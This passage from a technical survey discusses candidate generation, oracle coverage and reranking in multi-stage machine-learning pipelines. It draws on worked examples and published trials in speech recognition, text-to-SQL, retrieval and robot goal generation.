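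How much the second step can gain by reordering its 100 documents differs sharply between tasks. In the Congress task, each query has exactly one right passage, which is often missing from the top 100, so no reordering can score above 0.311 on NDCG@10, the rank-based score from the recommendation study. Reranking with a language model raised the score from 0.187 to 0.281, close to that limit. In a reference run whose pool always contained the right passage, GPT-5.2 scored 0.913, so the main difficulty is retrieving the passage in the first step.

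The authorship task had a better candidate list but a worse reranker. Reranking by relevance lowered the score from 0.211 to 0.080 because the language model ranked passages on the same topic higher. Instructing it to judge style and ignore topic raised the score only to 0.175. In the maths task, passing on 200 documents instead of 100 lowered the score by 0.010, although the longer list must contain at least as many relevant documents.

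### Why the right output is missing

A search can lose a good output, or the model can give it too low a probability. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) separates these cases by checking whether the model gave the true transcript a higher probability than the one the search returned. If it did, the error came from the search. The rate of search errors was at most 1%, and model errors were much more common. A wider beam would have fixed few of these errors directly, though it could still have included the true transcript lower in the candidate list.

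A better model improves coverage more on some inputs than on others. If each of K independent candidates is right with probability a on a given input, coverage, the probability that at least one is right, is 1 − (1 − a)^K. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the slope of this curve, K(1 − a)^(K−1), as the value of a small improvement in a. With ten candidates, raising a from 0 to 0.01 adds almost ten points of coverage, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 adds almost nothing.

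The paper tested this with a penalty that pushes samples apart. In a set of school-level word problems, ordinary sampling never solved 61 of the problems, and the penalty raised coverage on those by 54 points. Coverage did not improve on problems the model already solved more than 35% of the time. Some of the 54-point gain may be luck, since a second ordinary run would probably also solve a few of the 61. On a harder benchmark, coverage of the never-solved problems rose by 17 points.

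A recogniser's confidence also limits how varied its list of candidates can be. Novosad drew 64 times as many transcripts as needed and removed the duplicates, but three runs with different random seeds still gave identical lists of 16. The recogniser gave a meaningful probability to so few transcripts that repeated sampling found the same ones each time.

### Beam search, sampling and varied prompts at equal k

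Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, compared several ways of generating candidates with the same model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Their own method never produces the same output twice. It first generates the greedy output and records every point where another token had a probability above a threshold. It then follows the most probable of these unused branches, continuing greedily from there, and repeats until it has k outputs.

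In the heating example, the method writes "feet down", then goes back to the unused first word "heat" and writes "heat down". Its two outputs are certain to include the right command, whereas two random samples include it with probability 1 − 0.64², or 0.59.

The table gives the share of programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark for which at least one of k programs passed the tests.

| Method | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
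|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Beam search with a diversity term | not reported | 32.3% | 33.5% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 18.3% | 26.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.6 | 31.1% | 42.1% | 48.2% |
| Sampling above the threshold | 32.9% | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Enumeration above the threshold | 38.4% | 45.1% | 52.4% |

Beam search gains almost nothing from a longer list. Its coverage drops slightly from two candidates to four, which is possible because a beam of four needn't contain the outputs of a beam of two. Sampling at temperature 0.6 starts at the same coverage and gains 17 points as the list grows. At temperature 1 the samples vary more, but each is worse, and eight of them contain the right output about as often as two at temperature 0.6.

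At k = 8, enumeration is five points ahead of sampling with the same threshold. That is a difference of only eight of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the model is very small. Li and colleagues suggest that larger, more confident models have fewer plausible branches, which would make duplicates more common but also leave fewer alternatives to find.

Changing the input to the model tends to work better than changing the temperature. In a comparison with five SQL candidates each, *XiYan-SQL* found that temperature alone gave too little variety. Prompts with different worked examples gave a higher upper bound, and a mixture of separately trained models raised the accuracy of the selected query by about another two points. Similarly, *DeepEye-SQL* reports an upper bound of 81.1% for three generators that work in different ways, compared with 78.5% for the best one alone.

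Dönder and colleagues also found that their varied database descriptions gave final queries two points more accurate than temperature sampling did at every list length. However, they had searched for the best combination of descriptions at each length on a tenth of the development set, which may have favoured their method.

More variety doesn't always mean more coverage. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) describes a pilot in which prompts told the model to make its search hypotheses diverse. The hypotheses overlapped less, but each found fewer right entries and their combined coverage fell. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin and Fokkens (2025) tested asking for all n answers in one pass, and asking for one at a time with the earlier answers in view. Both methods gave more variety than parallel sampling at similar quality, but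 the comparison didn't measure coverage.

Drawing more samples doesn't always add new valid candidates. *HypoSpace* (2025) asks models for all the hypotheses that fit a set of observations. Tripling the number of samples didn't reliably raise the share of valid hypotheses found, and neither did changing the temperature. The models often produced more duplicates instead.

*More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) gives the clearest count of near-duplicates. A language model wrote 512 criticisms of each of ten research papers, which were checked against an answer key of 178 known issues. With independent sampling, only 656 of the 5,120 criticisms were distinct in meaning, and together they covered 80 issues. The researchers then rejected any criticism close to an earlier one, gave the model a list of points to avoid and continued until they again had 512 per paper. These criticisms covered 140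 issues, although the share that matched a known issue fell from 25% to 20%. This method also used five times as many tokens, and the last 128 criticisms per paper added only nine issues.

### What coverage leaves out

A reranker may close little of a large oracle gap. On the 250 lines that Ali and colleagues set aside for testing rerankers, ordinary beam search had an error rate of 7.97%, and the best of 25 candidates had 5.82%. The best reranker reached 7.88%, closing about 4% of the gap. Choosing the candidate most similar to the others made the error rate slightly worse, since the candidates often share the same mistake. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) also found that the best of 64 transcripts was significantly better than the one chosen by any reranking method it tested, and concludes that rerankers have room to improve.

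That conclusion assumes that something other than the answer key could identify the best candidate. Suppose the dots on three letters in a line of Arabic have faded, leaving two possible readings for each letter. If nothing else in the image or the language favours one reading, the eight combinations are equally likely. A list of all eight always contains the right one, so coverage is 100%, but a reranker picks it only one time in eight on average. The longer the list, the more of its coverage can come from such guesses.

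Wrong candidates also make the right one harder to select. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) found that sets of queries from one type of model either often contained the right query but were hard to vote on, or produced consistent votes but contained the right query less often. Combining a specialised model with a general one improved both. In *XiYan-SQL*, the accuracy of a selection model that received the queries in random order fell from 69.7% with five queries to 68.2% with ten, even though the upper bound rose.

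As with F₁ on Spider, the intermediate output that scores best on its own metric may not be the best input for the second stage. *XiYan-SQL* compares four column selections on BIRD by precision, recall and the accuracy of the final queries, averaged over three language models.

| Columns passed on | Precision | Recall | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 10.1% | 100% | 61.6% |
| CHESS selector | 85.9% | 74.8% | 63.3% |
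| XiYan-SQL, first pass | 74.9% | 83.6% | 63.8% |
| XiYan-SQL, second pass | 54.9% | 89.8% | 63.0% |

An oracle that picked the selection with the highest recall would pass on every column and get the lowest final accuracy. F₆, which tracked final accuracy well on Spider, isn't highest for the best selection here either. Calculated from these averages, it is highest for the second pass (0.88) and lowest for the CHESS selector (0.75), even though the CHESS selector led to more accurate queries than the second pass. The differences in final accuracy are small, at most 2.2 points, and the order may differ among the three language models. An oracle that scored each selection by its final query would avoid this problem, but it would need k second-stage runs for each input.

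## Trials of rerankers on candidate lists

In a reranker trial, the reranker chooses among the candidates using a score that a deployed system could compute, rather than the answer key. The result is the share of the oracle gap that the reranker recovers, which is negative if it does worse than the greedy output. The share is between a tenth and a fifth in most of the trials below that report enough figures to calculate it.

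### How rerankers score a candidate

The score that takes the least compute is the generator's own probability for the whole candidate. Each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one, so longer candidates score lower, and many systems compare the average log-probability per token instead. Reranking by this score would correct greedy decoding's mistake in the heating example, but it still picks the wrong candidate when the generator gives that candidate the higher probability.

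Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection looks for the candidate that agrees best with the whole list. For each candidate y, it supposes in turn that each yⱼ on the list is the truth, counts the errors that y would then contain, and takes a weighted average of the counts. It chooses the y that minimises

Σⱼ wⱼ · L(y, yⱼ)

where L(y, yⱼ) is the number of errors in y if yⱼ is right, and wⱼ is the weight of yⱼ, usually an estimate of how probable it is. The table uses invented weights for three transcripts and counts wrong words.

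| Transcript | Weight | Expected wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| feet down | 0.40 | 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.85 |
| heat down | 0.35 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.65 |
| heat town | 0.25 | 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.15 |

"Feet down" has the highest weight, but MBR chooses "heat down" because it differs from each of the others by only one word. If every difference counted as one error regardless of size, MBR would choose the candidate with the highest total weight. For equally weighted samples, this is a majority vote. MBR fails when most candidates share a mistake, as they did for the Arabic manuscripts studied by Ali and colleagues.

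An outside language model can score how plausible each candidate is as text. RoBERTa, for example, predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides of it. Hiding each token of a transcript in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens gives the transcript's pseudo-log-likelihood. This score does not depend on the audio. "When did the first dynasty end?" is good English, so RoBERTa would hardly penalise it for the missing "Qing".

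Developers can also train a ranker on lists for which they have the answer key. One common type, the cross-encoder, reads the query and a candidate together and estimates the probability that the candidate is relevant. Lei and Liang (2026), in *Generate-then-Rank*, instead continue training the generator, so that its own probabilities put better candidates first. For each pair of a better and a worse candidate, they minimise

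log(1 + exp(s_worse − s_better + margin))

where s is the average log-probability per token. The loss is large when the worse candidate scores higher, and it approaches zero as the better one pulls ahead. The margin is proportional to the difference in quality, so the training pushes bad candidates down harder than nearly right ones.

A hard check, such as running a program's tests or parsing its code, rejects candidates outright. *Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (Considine, 2025) applies one to code with syntax errors. The system constructs every valid string within a few edits of the broken one, so no invalid candidate reaches the ranking step. For example, if the only rule is that brackets must match, the broken string "())" has three valid repairs within one edit: "()", "(())" and "()()". Because the grammar can't rank valid repairs, a fast model picks out the most probable ones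 and a larger language model reranks those. On Python errors that take up to three edits to fix, the first suggestion was correct up to five times as often as with earlier systems under comparable resource limits. That gain comes from the complete candidate list as well as from the ranking.

### Scores from the recogniser itself

The most detailed trial of these methods is Novosad's study of a small speech recogniser, Zipformer-S, on 2,864 recordings from audiobooks. The greedy transcripts had a word error rate of 6.02%. Oracle selection lowered it to 4.44% with 16 candidates and 3.53% with 128, so the oracle gaps were 1.58 and 2.49 percentage points.

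He first tried eleven scores based only on the recogniser, using lists of 16 candidates. They included the recogniser's probability for each transcript, with and without an adjustment for length, and MBR with several kinds of weights. One score averaged the outputs of repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. Another came from a small network trained on 14 features of the candidates, such as their length and how much they agreed with one another. None improved significantly on the greedy output. The largest gain came from MBR with the recogniser's probabilities flattened, which reached 5.99%.

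MBR with the original probabilities nearly always returned the greedy transcript, because that transcript held almost all the weight. Even with 128 candidates, MBR returned a different transcript for only 11 of the 2,864 recordings.

In Novosad's ablations, an exploratory run reached 5.98%, which would have closed about 10% of what he first took to be the gap. When he repeated it with five random seeds, none gave a significant gain, and three did worse than the greedy output.

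Novosad concludes that no recombination of the recogniser's internal information can close the gap. Eleven failed attempts are strong evidence about this recogniser, but they can't rule out every possible score. None of the eleven attempts applied a second, differently trained recogniser to the audio, and such a recogniser might make different mistakes.

### Adding an outside language model

He then used RoBERTa to set the weights for MBR. A candidate's weight is proportional to exp(PLL / τ), where PLL is its pseudo-log-likelihood and τ is a temperature. The loss L is the character error rate between two candidates. The recogniser supplies the list but has no other effect on the choice.

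The error rate depends heavily on the temperature τ. If two transcripts differ by 10 in pseudo-log-likelihood, the more plausible one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other at τ = 1, but only 2.7 times at τ = 10. At τ = 1, MBR therefore returns the transcript with the highest RoBERTa score, and with 16 candidates the error rate rose to 7.93%. With 128 candidates, the error rate was 6.00% at τ = 5, 5.69% at τ = 6 and 5.51% at τ = 9, then rose to 5.82% at τ = 50, where the weights are nearly equal.

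Novosad fixed τ at 10 and varied the list length. He also measured how well each model ordered the candidates for a recording, using the rank correlation between the candidates' scores and their word error rates. A perfect ranker would have a correlation of −1, since higher scores should go with lower error.

| Candidates | Oracle error | Error, MBR with RoBERTa | Correlation, recogniser | Correlation, RoBERTa |
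|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.25% | 6.20% | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| 16 | 4.44% | 5.79% | −0.35 | −0.48 |
| 128 | 3.53% | 5.53% | −0.27 | −0.46 |

With four candidates, the recogniser and RoBERTa rank equally well, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection does slightly worse than the greedy output. As the list grows, the recogniser's ranking gets much worse and RoBERTa's gets only a little worse. MBR recovers 14.7% of the oracle gap with 16 candidates and 19.8% with 128.

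Novosad's explanation is that the recogniser emits either a token or a blank for each slice of audio, so the same text can arise from many patterns of blanks. He suggests that longer lists contain more of these near-duplicates, whose scores differ for reasons unrelated to the words. This can be only part of the explanation, since on average 114 of the 128 candidates were distinct texts. The difference between the models was largest on the 665 recordings where reranking could help, those whose list of 16 included a better transcript than the greedy one. On these, the recogniser's correlation weakened to −0.24, while RoBERTa's stayed at −0.48.

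Combining agreement among candidates with RoBERTa's weights gave an error rate of 5.53%, lower than either alone. Equal-weight MBR, which uses only agreement, had an error rate of 6.04% on lists of 16. Choosing the transcript that RoBERTa rated highest gave 9.75% on lists of 128, far worse than no reranking. Choosing the transcript with the highest weighted sum of the two models' scores gave 5.89%, and this method barely improved as the list grew beyond eight candidates.

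Novosad ran the method unchanged on a held-out set to check that he hadn't tuned it to the development recordings. The error rate fell from 5.96% to 5.42%, which closed 20.7% of the oracle gap on that set.

The other four fifths of the gap comes from failing to choose the best candidate. On the development set, 964 recordings had at least one candidate among the 128 that was better than the greedy transcript, and MBR picked the best one for only 137 of them, though its choice was within one word of the best for 83% of the 964. Searching 63 combinations of weights, temperatures and ways of counting errors lowered the error rate only from 5.53% to 5.46%.

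Novosad trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to rank candidate lists from 28,539 recordings, but the best combination with RoBERTa gave it a weight of zero. The recordings came from the recogniser's own training data, where the greedy transcripts had an error rate of 1.09% and picking the best candidate in each list would have lowered it only to 1.08%, so the ranker had almost no realistic mistakes to learn from. Developers training a reranker should therefore collect lists on inputs that the first stage did not train on.

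### Where the same recipe fails

Novosad also ran the recipe on a larger recogniser, two other kinds of speech and four levels of background noise, without changing any setting. The recipe gave a significant improvement in 11 of 13 conditions, some of which are in the table.

| Condition | Candidates | Greedy error | Oracle error | Reranked error | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer audiobook recordings | 16 | 2.37% | 1.54% | 2.28% | 10% |
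| Larger recogniser | 128 | 4.78% | 2.73% | 4.43% | 17% |
| TED talks | 128 | 11.30% | 7.51% | 10.57% | 19% |
| Noise at a tenth of the speech's power | 16 | 8.04% | 6.26% | 7.80% | 14% |
| Noise as loud as the speech | 16 | 17.88% | 15.57% | 17.64% | not significant |
| European Parliament speeches | 128 | 18.29% | 17.97% | 18.33% | none |

No reranker could have helped much on the European Parliament speeches. The greedy transcripts had many errors, but for 91.5% of the speeches, none of the 128 candidates was better. Even an oracle that always picked the best candidate would have gained only 0.3 points.

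Novosad's explanation for the loudest noise, that the candidates were poor, is less convincing. A third of the recordings had a better candidate on the list, and the oracle gap was 2.3 points, the largest of the four noise levels. The average gain was also about the same as with less noise, but a few recordings with very high error rates produced most of it, so the gain could be due to chance.

### A score that helps one task and harms another

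*Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's entry to a competition in which one system transcribes, translates, summarises or answers questions about recordings of up to 15 minutes. The entry's reranker receives the recording, the instruction and the candidates, but no task label.

Each list has 17 candidates: the greedy output for the whole recording, 15 samples, and the greedy output for the same recording cut into short segments. The scoring model is Qwen2.5-Omni, from which KIT built the generator. The table gives the change from the greedy output. The first row is word error rate, so lower is better. The other rows measure translation quality or similarity to a reference answer, so higher is better.

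| Task | Greedy | Oracle | Probability | MBR | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 40.8 | −32.1 | −24.9 | +3.1 | −19.3 |
| Question answering | 37.2 | +14.4 | −11.1 | +0.2 | −3.3 |
| Summaries | 29.4 | +3.9 | −8.6 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Translation | 75.3 | +6.1 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

Choosing the most probable candidate recovers 78% of the oracle gap in transcription, by far the largest share in these trials. It recovers 15% of the gap in translation, but it makes answers and summaries much worse than they are without reranking.

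The segmented candidate explains both results. The generator transcribes short segments far better than long recordings. In a separate test, segmenting the audio lowered its word error rate from 38% to 12%. But answering a question about a whole talk requires the whole talk, and the same segmentation lowered the question-answering score from 40 to −11, on a scale that allows negative scores. The probability score picked the segmented candidate for 23% of the questions and 35% of the summaries. MBR never picked it for either task because its text differs from that of the other 16 candidates, and MBR missed it in transcription for the same reason.

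The combined method takes the candidate on which both scores agree. If they disagree, the scoring model compares the two choices directly. This closed 60% of the oracle gap in transcription, avoided most of the losses on the other tasks, and gave the best average over the four tasks. It still did worse than the greedy output on questions and summaries. The gains were reliable only in English and Chinese, so KIT used reranking for those two languages and not for German or Italian.

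In transcription, the reranker mostly identifies which route through the system suits the task. Always transcribing from the segments would have given an error rate of about 12%, compared with roughly 16% for selecting by probability score. A better first stage would have reduced errors more than either. KIT's second entry, a two-stage pipeline with a recogniser suited to long recordings, had an error rate of 5.9%, below the 8.7% that oracle selection would have given.

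Ugan and colleagues also had a language model compare candidates directly. In their sequential method, the model compares the greedy output, always in first position, with each of the other candidates in turn, and the winner goes through to the next comparison. The model favoured the first position. Its rate of wrongly picking the first candidate averaged 35 points higher than its rate of wrongly picking the second. Comparing every pair once reduced this gap to 3 points but didn't improve the results. All the direct-comparison methods did worse than the greedy output on average over the four tasks.

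### Goals for household robots

Lei and Liang tested their trained ranker on a first stage that turns an instruction into a formal goal for a robot's planner. For "wash dishes with dishwasher", the goal is for the dishwasher to be closed and on, with a plate, a cup and dish soap inside. The greedy output left out the soap. A planner working from that goal could finish its plan without an error and still not wash the dishes properly.

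The first stage is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 274 instructions. For each of 68 other instructions, it produced nine outputs, with an average of 3.4 different goals among them. Scores are F₁ over all the conditions in the goals. The greedy output scored 0.716, the trained ranker 0.736 and oracle selection 0.823, so the ranker recovered about 19% of the gap between greedy output and oracle selection. Part of that difference may have other causes, because the candidates came from an earlier version of the model whose own greedy score was 0.712. Ranking by that version's probabilities scored 0.726, recovering 13% of the gap between its own greedy output and oracle selection.

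Lei and Liang examined the earlier version's errors in relations between objects, such as the cup being in the dishwasher. The selected goal had every relation right for 38 of the 68 instructions. For 11 others, no candidate was better than the one selected. For the remaining 19, the list contained a better goal, usually among the three highest-scoring candidates, but the ranker chose a goal better than the greedy output in only 6 of these cases.

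The scores for the dishwasher example suggest why this is difficult. The complete goal had an average probability of 98.6% per token, the goal without soap 98.3%, and a goal without soap or cup 97.8%. Most tokens in a goal are punctuation and names that every candidate shares, so a missing condition hardly changes the average. Training widened the gap between the complete goal and the one without soap by less than a tenth of a point.

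The evidence is thin. Lei and Liang trained the ranker on only 73 comparisons, with a single random seed, and tested it on 68 instructions they had inspected repeatedly. Another standard method of training on preferences scored 0.735. Lei and Liang didn't run the planner, so the effect on a robot's success is unknown.

### Comparing a reranker with no reranker

Some trials compare rerankers only with one another, which can't show whether any of them improves on the first stage. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, also score the first stage without a reranker. Their first stage retrieves 50 passages from Greek legal, financial, medical, energy and general documents, and a cross-encoder reorders them. They tested an Nvidia cross-encoder as published and after further training on 394,579 pairs of a Greek query and a passage. They measured NDCG@10, as in the recommendation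 study.

| Ranking | 750 queries | 2,580 queries |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.798 | 0.825 |
| Published cross-encoder | 0.792 | 0.857 |
| Cross-encoder after Greek training | 0.845 | 0.886 |

On the first set of queries, the published cross-encoder was no better than leaving the passages in their original order. It lowered the score on general documents by 0.050 and raised it on legal ones by 0.039, so the effects nearly cancelled out. On the larger set, it clearly improved the score. The two runs also used different document collections, so the change cannot be attributed to the query set alone. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew their first conclusion, that an untrained reranker contributes nothing, and now call its contribution inconsistent. The cross-encoder with Greek training beat the baseline in both runs.

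They report no oracle score, but NDCG can't exceed 1, which sets a lower limit on the share of the oracle gap that reranking recovered. On the larger set the gap is at most 1 − 0.825 = 0.175. The trained cross-encoder gained 0.061, or at least 35% of the gap, and the published cross-encoder recovered at least 18%. These shares are probably too high for real use, because language models wrote the queries from the passages and the wording often overlaps. In their own unpublished comparison, the advantage over plain keyword search was about half as large on real users' queries.

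### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

A reranker can fail by giving high scores to the same wrong candidates as the generator. The extreme cases are the recogniser's own scores and the small models of Agrawal and colleagues that checked their own answers. Using a different model doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often different judges make the same mistakes. They collected 5,003 judgments on essays, chat replies and chemistry answers that have human labels. One judge, Jev, is a fast classifier that returns only probabilities. The others are language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before they answer.

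When Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second classifier, from Perplexity, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%.

This makes a second opinion much less informative. Suppose Jev is confident about an answer and another judge agrees. The other judge agrees 96% of the time when Jev is wrong and at most 100% of the time when Jev is right. By Bayes' rule, its agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by at most 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04. If the judges' errors were independent, its agreement could nearly double those odds.

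A system that sent Jev's uncertain cases to a language model was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. Using more expensive language models from the same makers didn't raise that limit. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Some of their shared apparent errors may come from the labels, since human raters can follow conventions that the written criteria leave out.

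A reranker is more likely to correct errors if it draws on different information from the generator. RoBERTa helped Novosad's recogniser because it had been trained on a large amount of written English, whereas adding a second language model, GPT-2, gave no significant further gain. A test that runs a program doesn't depend on how plausible the code looks, but it catches only the errors it checks for. Most of the wrong queries that DIN-SQL produced after an omission ran without an error.

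### When the reranker replaces right answers

A reranker can also fail by replacing right outputs with wrong ones. Chen, Hou and Rui (2026), in *When Rerankers Work Together*, measure these losses separately from the gains. The repair rate is the share of the baseline's misses that the reranker corrects, and the breakage rate is the share of the baseline's hits that it loses. By the break-even rule, the more often the baseline is right, the lower the breakage rate must be to avoid a net loss at a given repair rate.

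Chen and colleagues compared rankers on 870 questions, each paired with a long book excerpt that contains a short piece of evidence for the answer. A light ranker trained on web search data scores every sentence. A heavier cross-encoder can then rescore the best ones, and a language model answers from the sentences that fit within 30% of the excerpt's length.

| Selection | Evidence kept | Questions answered correctly |
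|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder only | 50.7% | 21.5% |
| Light ranker, then cross-encoder | 72.5% | 28.5% |
| Light ranker only | 86.1% | 31.5% |

The two-step system kept 22 points more evidence than the cross-encoder alone but 13.6 points less than the light ranker alone. A trial that compared it only with the cross-encoder would have missed this loss. The light ranker kept the evidence for 86.1% of questions, so the cross-encoder must have discarded it for at least 16% of those (0.136 / 0.861). The effect on answers depended on the pairing. With another reranker, Provence, as the second step, the evidence kept also fell, but the share of correct answers was practically unchanged.

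### Overriding the greedy output only when it is doubtful

A reranker can replace a correct greedy output with a wrong one. One remedy is to keep the greedy output when the generator is confident and rerank only the rest. Take the reranker in the running example whose selection accuracy of 0.75 was too low to break even, and suppose the generator's confidence splits the inputs into two groups.

| Group | Share of inputs | Greedy output right | Right candidate on the list | Reranker right |
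|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 60% | 90% | 95% | 71% |
| Uncertain | 40% | 40% | 82.5% | 62% |

Keeping the greedy output for the confident group and reranking only the uncertain group gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.62, or about 79% correct. Final accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.67, whereas reranking everything lowered it to 0.605. The same reranker helps here because it needs a selection accuracy of only 0.40 / 0.825, or 0.48, to break even on the uncertain group. The example assumes that it selects equally well in both groups. If its selection accuracy on the uncertain group were 0.50, the gate would gain half a point.

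*When Reranking Hurts* (Dabod, Cohen and Stanovsky, 2026) tested a gate of this kind on lists of worked examples rather than outputs. A search step finds 100 examples similar to the input, and the language model receives the best five in its prompt. The reranker reorders the 100 by how well each helps the model predict the input, which uses 13 times as many tokens in translation and 30 times as many in text classification.

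Their gate first has the model answer with the five examples in search order, then computes

U = 1 − 1 / perplexity

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so U is one minus that mean. The greedy transcript "feet down", with a probability of 0.5 for each word, has U = 0.5. An output with a probability of 0.98 for each token has U = 0.02. The system reranks only if U exceeds a threshold, which Dabod and colleagues set on a small development sample.

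| Method | Translation (BLEU) | Classification accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 37.09 | 79.88% | 100% |
| Always rerank | 38.32 | 80.73% | 0% |
| Rerank when uncertain | 38.42 | 80.81% | 21% and 54% |

The figures are averages over eight language models. The gate matched full reranking with less computation but did not significantly beat it. Choosing the thresholds in hindsight on the test data would have added a further 0.3 BLEU points and 0.6 points of accuracy, so a better gate could also improve quality.

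Dabod and colleagues also read 60 cases in which the model was confident and reranking made the output worse. In 44 of them, the search had found examples with nearly the same sentence pattern as the input, and the reranker had replaced them with examples on the same topic but with a different pattern.

The gate depends on the generator being uncertain when it is wrong. Dabod and colleagues found counterexamples, including a model that confidently copied the answer from a nearly identical news article. A gate passes such errors through without reranking. In the worked example, the generator is confident but wrong on 6% of inputs, and for half of these the list contains a correct candidate that the reranker never scores.

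## Trials that run the second stage on several candidates

A reranker has to choose a transcript or a set of columns before the second stage runs. A system can instead run the second stage on every candidate and choose among the final outputs. In the Qing dynasty example, summing over three transcripts did this and reached 1912, although the most probable transcript was wrong.

The procedure usually has four steps.

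1. The first stage produces k intermediate outputs by beam search, sampling or enumeration.
2. The second stage runs m times on each of them, which gives a pool of k × m final outputs.
3. The system groups final outputs that amount to the same thing, such as queries that return the same result.
4. It scores each group and returns a member of the best one. The score may be the group's size (a vote), its size weighted by the first stage's probabilities, or the result of a check such as a program's tests.

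The second stage then takes up to k × m times as much compute as in a greedy pipeline, though merging identical intermediate outputs saves some runs. Compute grows much faster when several earlier stages feed the same later one, because n stages with k candidates each give kⁿ combinations, or 2,500 for two stages with 50 candidates each.

### Sampling the whole pipeline

Finkel and colleagues gave the classic statement of this idea in 2006, when pipelines were chains of small statistical models. They treat the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a set of random variables linked by arrows that show which depend directly on which. Each stage is a variable whose possible values are all the outputs it could produce. The probability of one complete run is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on the outputs that the stage received:

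P(a₁, …, aₙ) = P(a₁ | inputs of stage 1) × … × P(aₙ | inputs of stage n)

As in the Qing example, the probability of a final answer is the sum of this product over all possible earlier outputs. A sentence has exponentially many possible grammatical analyses, so Finkel and colleagues approximate the sum by running the pipeline many times, sampling an output at each stage, and returning the most common final output.

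The number of samples needed depends mainly on the final output. A yes-or-no answer needs few samples, even if the intermediate outputs could take billions of forms. Finkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under mild conditions, the extra error from using N samples instead of the exact sum shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

They tested the method on semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom. In a sentence about a car maker selling cars, the car maker is the agent and the cars are the patient. The first stage parses the sentence into a tree of phrases, and the second assigns roles to the phrases. If no phrase in the tree corresponds to the agent, the second stage will almost certainly miss it. The table gives F-measures (F₁) for all roles, with sampling results averaged over four runs of 50 samples.

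| Test text | Greedy parse | 50 best parses | 50 sampled parses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (newspaper articles) | 76.58% | 77.16% | 77.31% |
| Brown corpus (mixed American texts) | 63.38% | 64.69% | 64.64% |

Finkel and colleagues trained the parser on newspaper articles, so it probably makes more mistakes on the Brown texts, which would explain why several parses help more there. Even so, the gains are small compared with the loss from parsing errors. A closely related labeller scored 91.2% with true parses and 80.0% with automatic ones, a loss of 11 points, and sampling recovered 0.7 points on the newspaper text.

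The second task was to decide whether one passage follows from another. The pipeline tags names, parses the sentences and then answers yes or no. With 25 samples, accuracy rose from 59.13% to 60.88%, where guessing gives 50%. The test had 800 pairs, so the gain is about 14 more correct answers and could be partly due to chance.

Sampling also avoids a problem with k-best lists. The parser's grammar splits each grammatical category into many subcategories, so several derivations can produce the same tree. A list of the 50 most probable derivations contained only about half as many distinct parses. With 50 samples, the labeller considered about 25% more possible labellings of the Brown sentences than with the 50-best list. The extra variety didn't improve the results, though. The two methods scored within 0.15 points of each other in all four comparisons. Sampling's main practical advantage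 was that it was easier to program, and adding more stages didn't make it harder.

### Passing on probabilities instead of candidates

Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, uses the first stage's alternatives in a single second-stage run. His second stage scores possible outputs by adding up weighted features, such as "a noun depends on a verb". An ordinary pipeline counts a feature as present only if it appears in the first stage's top choice. Bunescu instead sets the feature's value to the probability that the first stage assigns to it. If a tagger is 60% sure that a word is a noun and 40% sure that it is a verb, the noun feature counts 0.6 and the verb feature 0.4. He also trains the second stage on these fractions so that it can learn how much to rely on uncertain information.

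In a parser that finds which word each word depends on, this raised accuracy from 88.51% to 88.70%. The tagger was already right on 96.25% of words, so it left few errors to recover from. The gain was larger in a system that uses features from the parser's output, which is less reliable than the tagger's, to find mentions of people. The area under its precision-recall curve rose from 74.38 to 76.78.

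The method works only if the second stage accepts fractional features and the first stage can compute their probabilities. Some of the parser's features involve the tags of four words, so each pair of words has about 4.5 million possible tag combinations. Bunescu had to treat the tags as largely independent and drop improbable ones to make the computation feasible.

### Dividing a budget between the stages

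With a fixed number of final candidates, a system can complete many intermediate outputs once each or a few of them several times. *SemiRetro* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of both retrosynthesis stages at several list lengths, which allows a rough comparison of the two options. The last column below is the product of the two accuracies, which estimates how often the pool contains the right reactants.

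| Reaction centres | Completions of each | Right centre on the list | Right completion, given the true centre | Right reactants in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 69.3% | 96.0% | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 87.5% | 92.6% | 81% |
| 3 | 2 | 93.3% | 87.6% | 82% |
| 5 | 1 | 97.9% | 73.1% | 72% |

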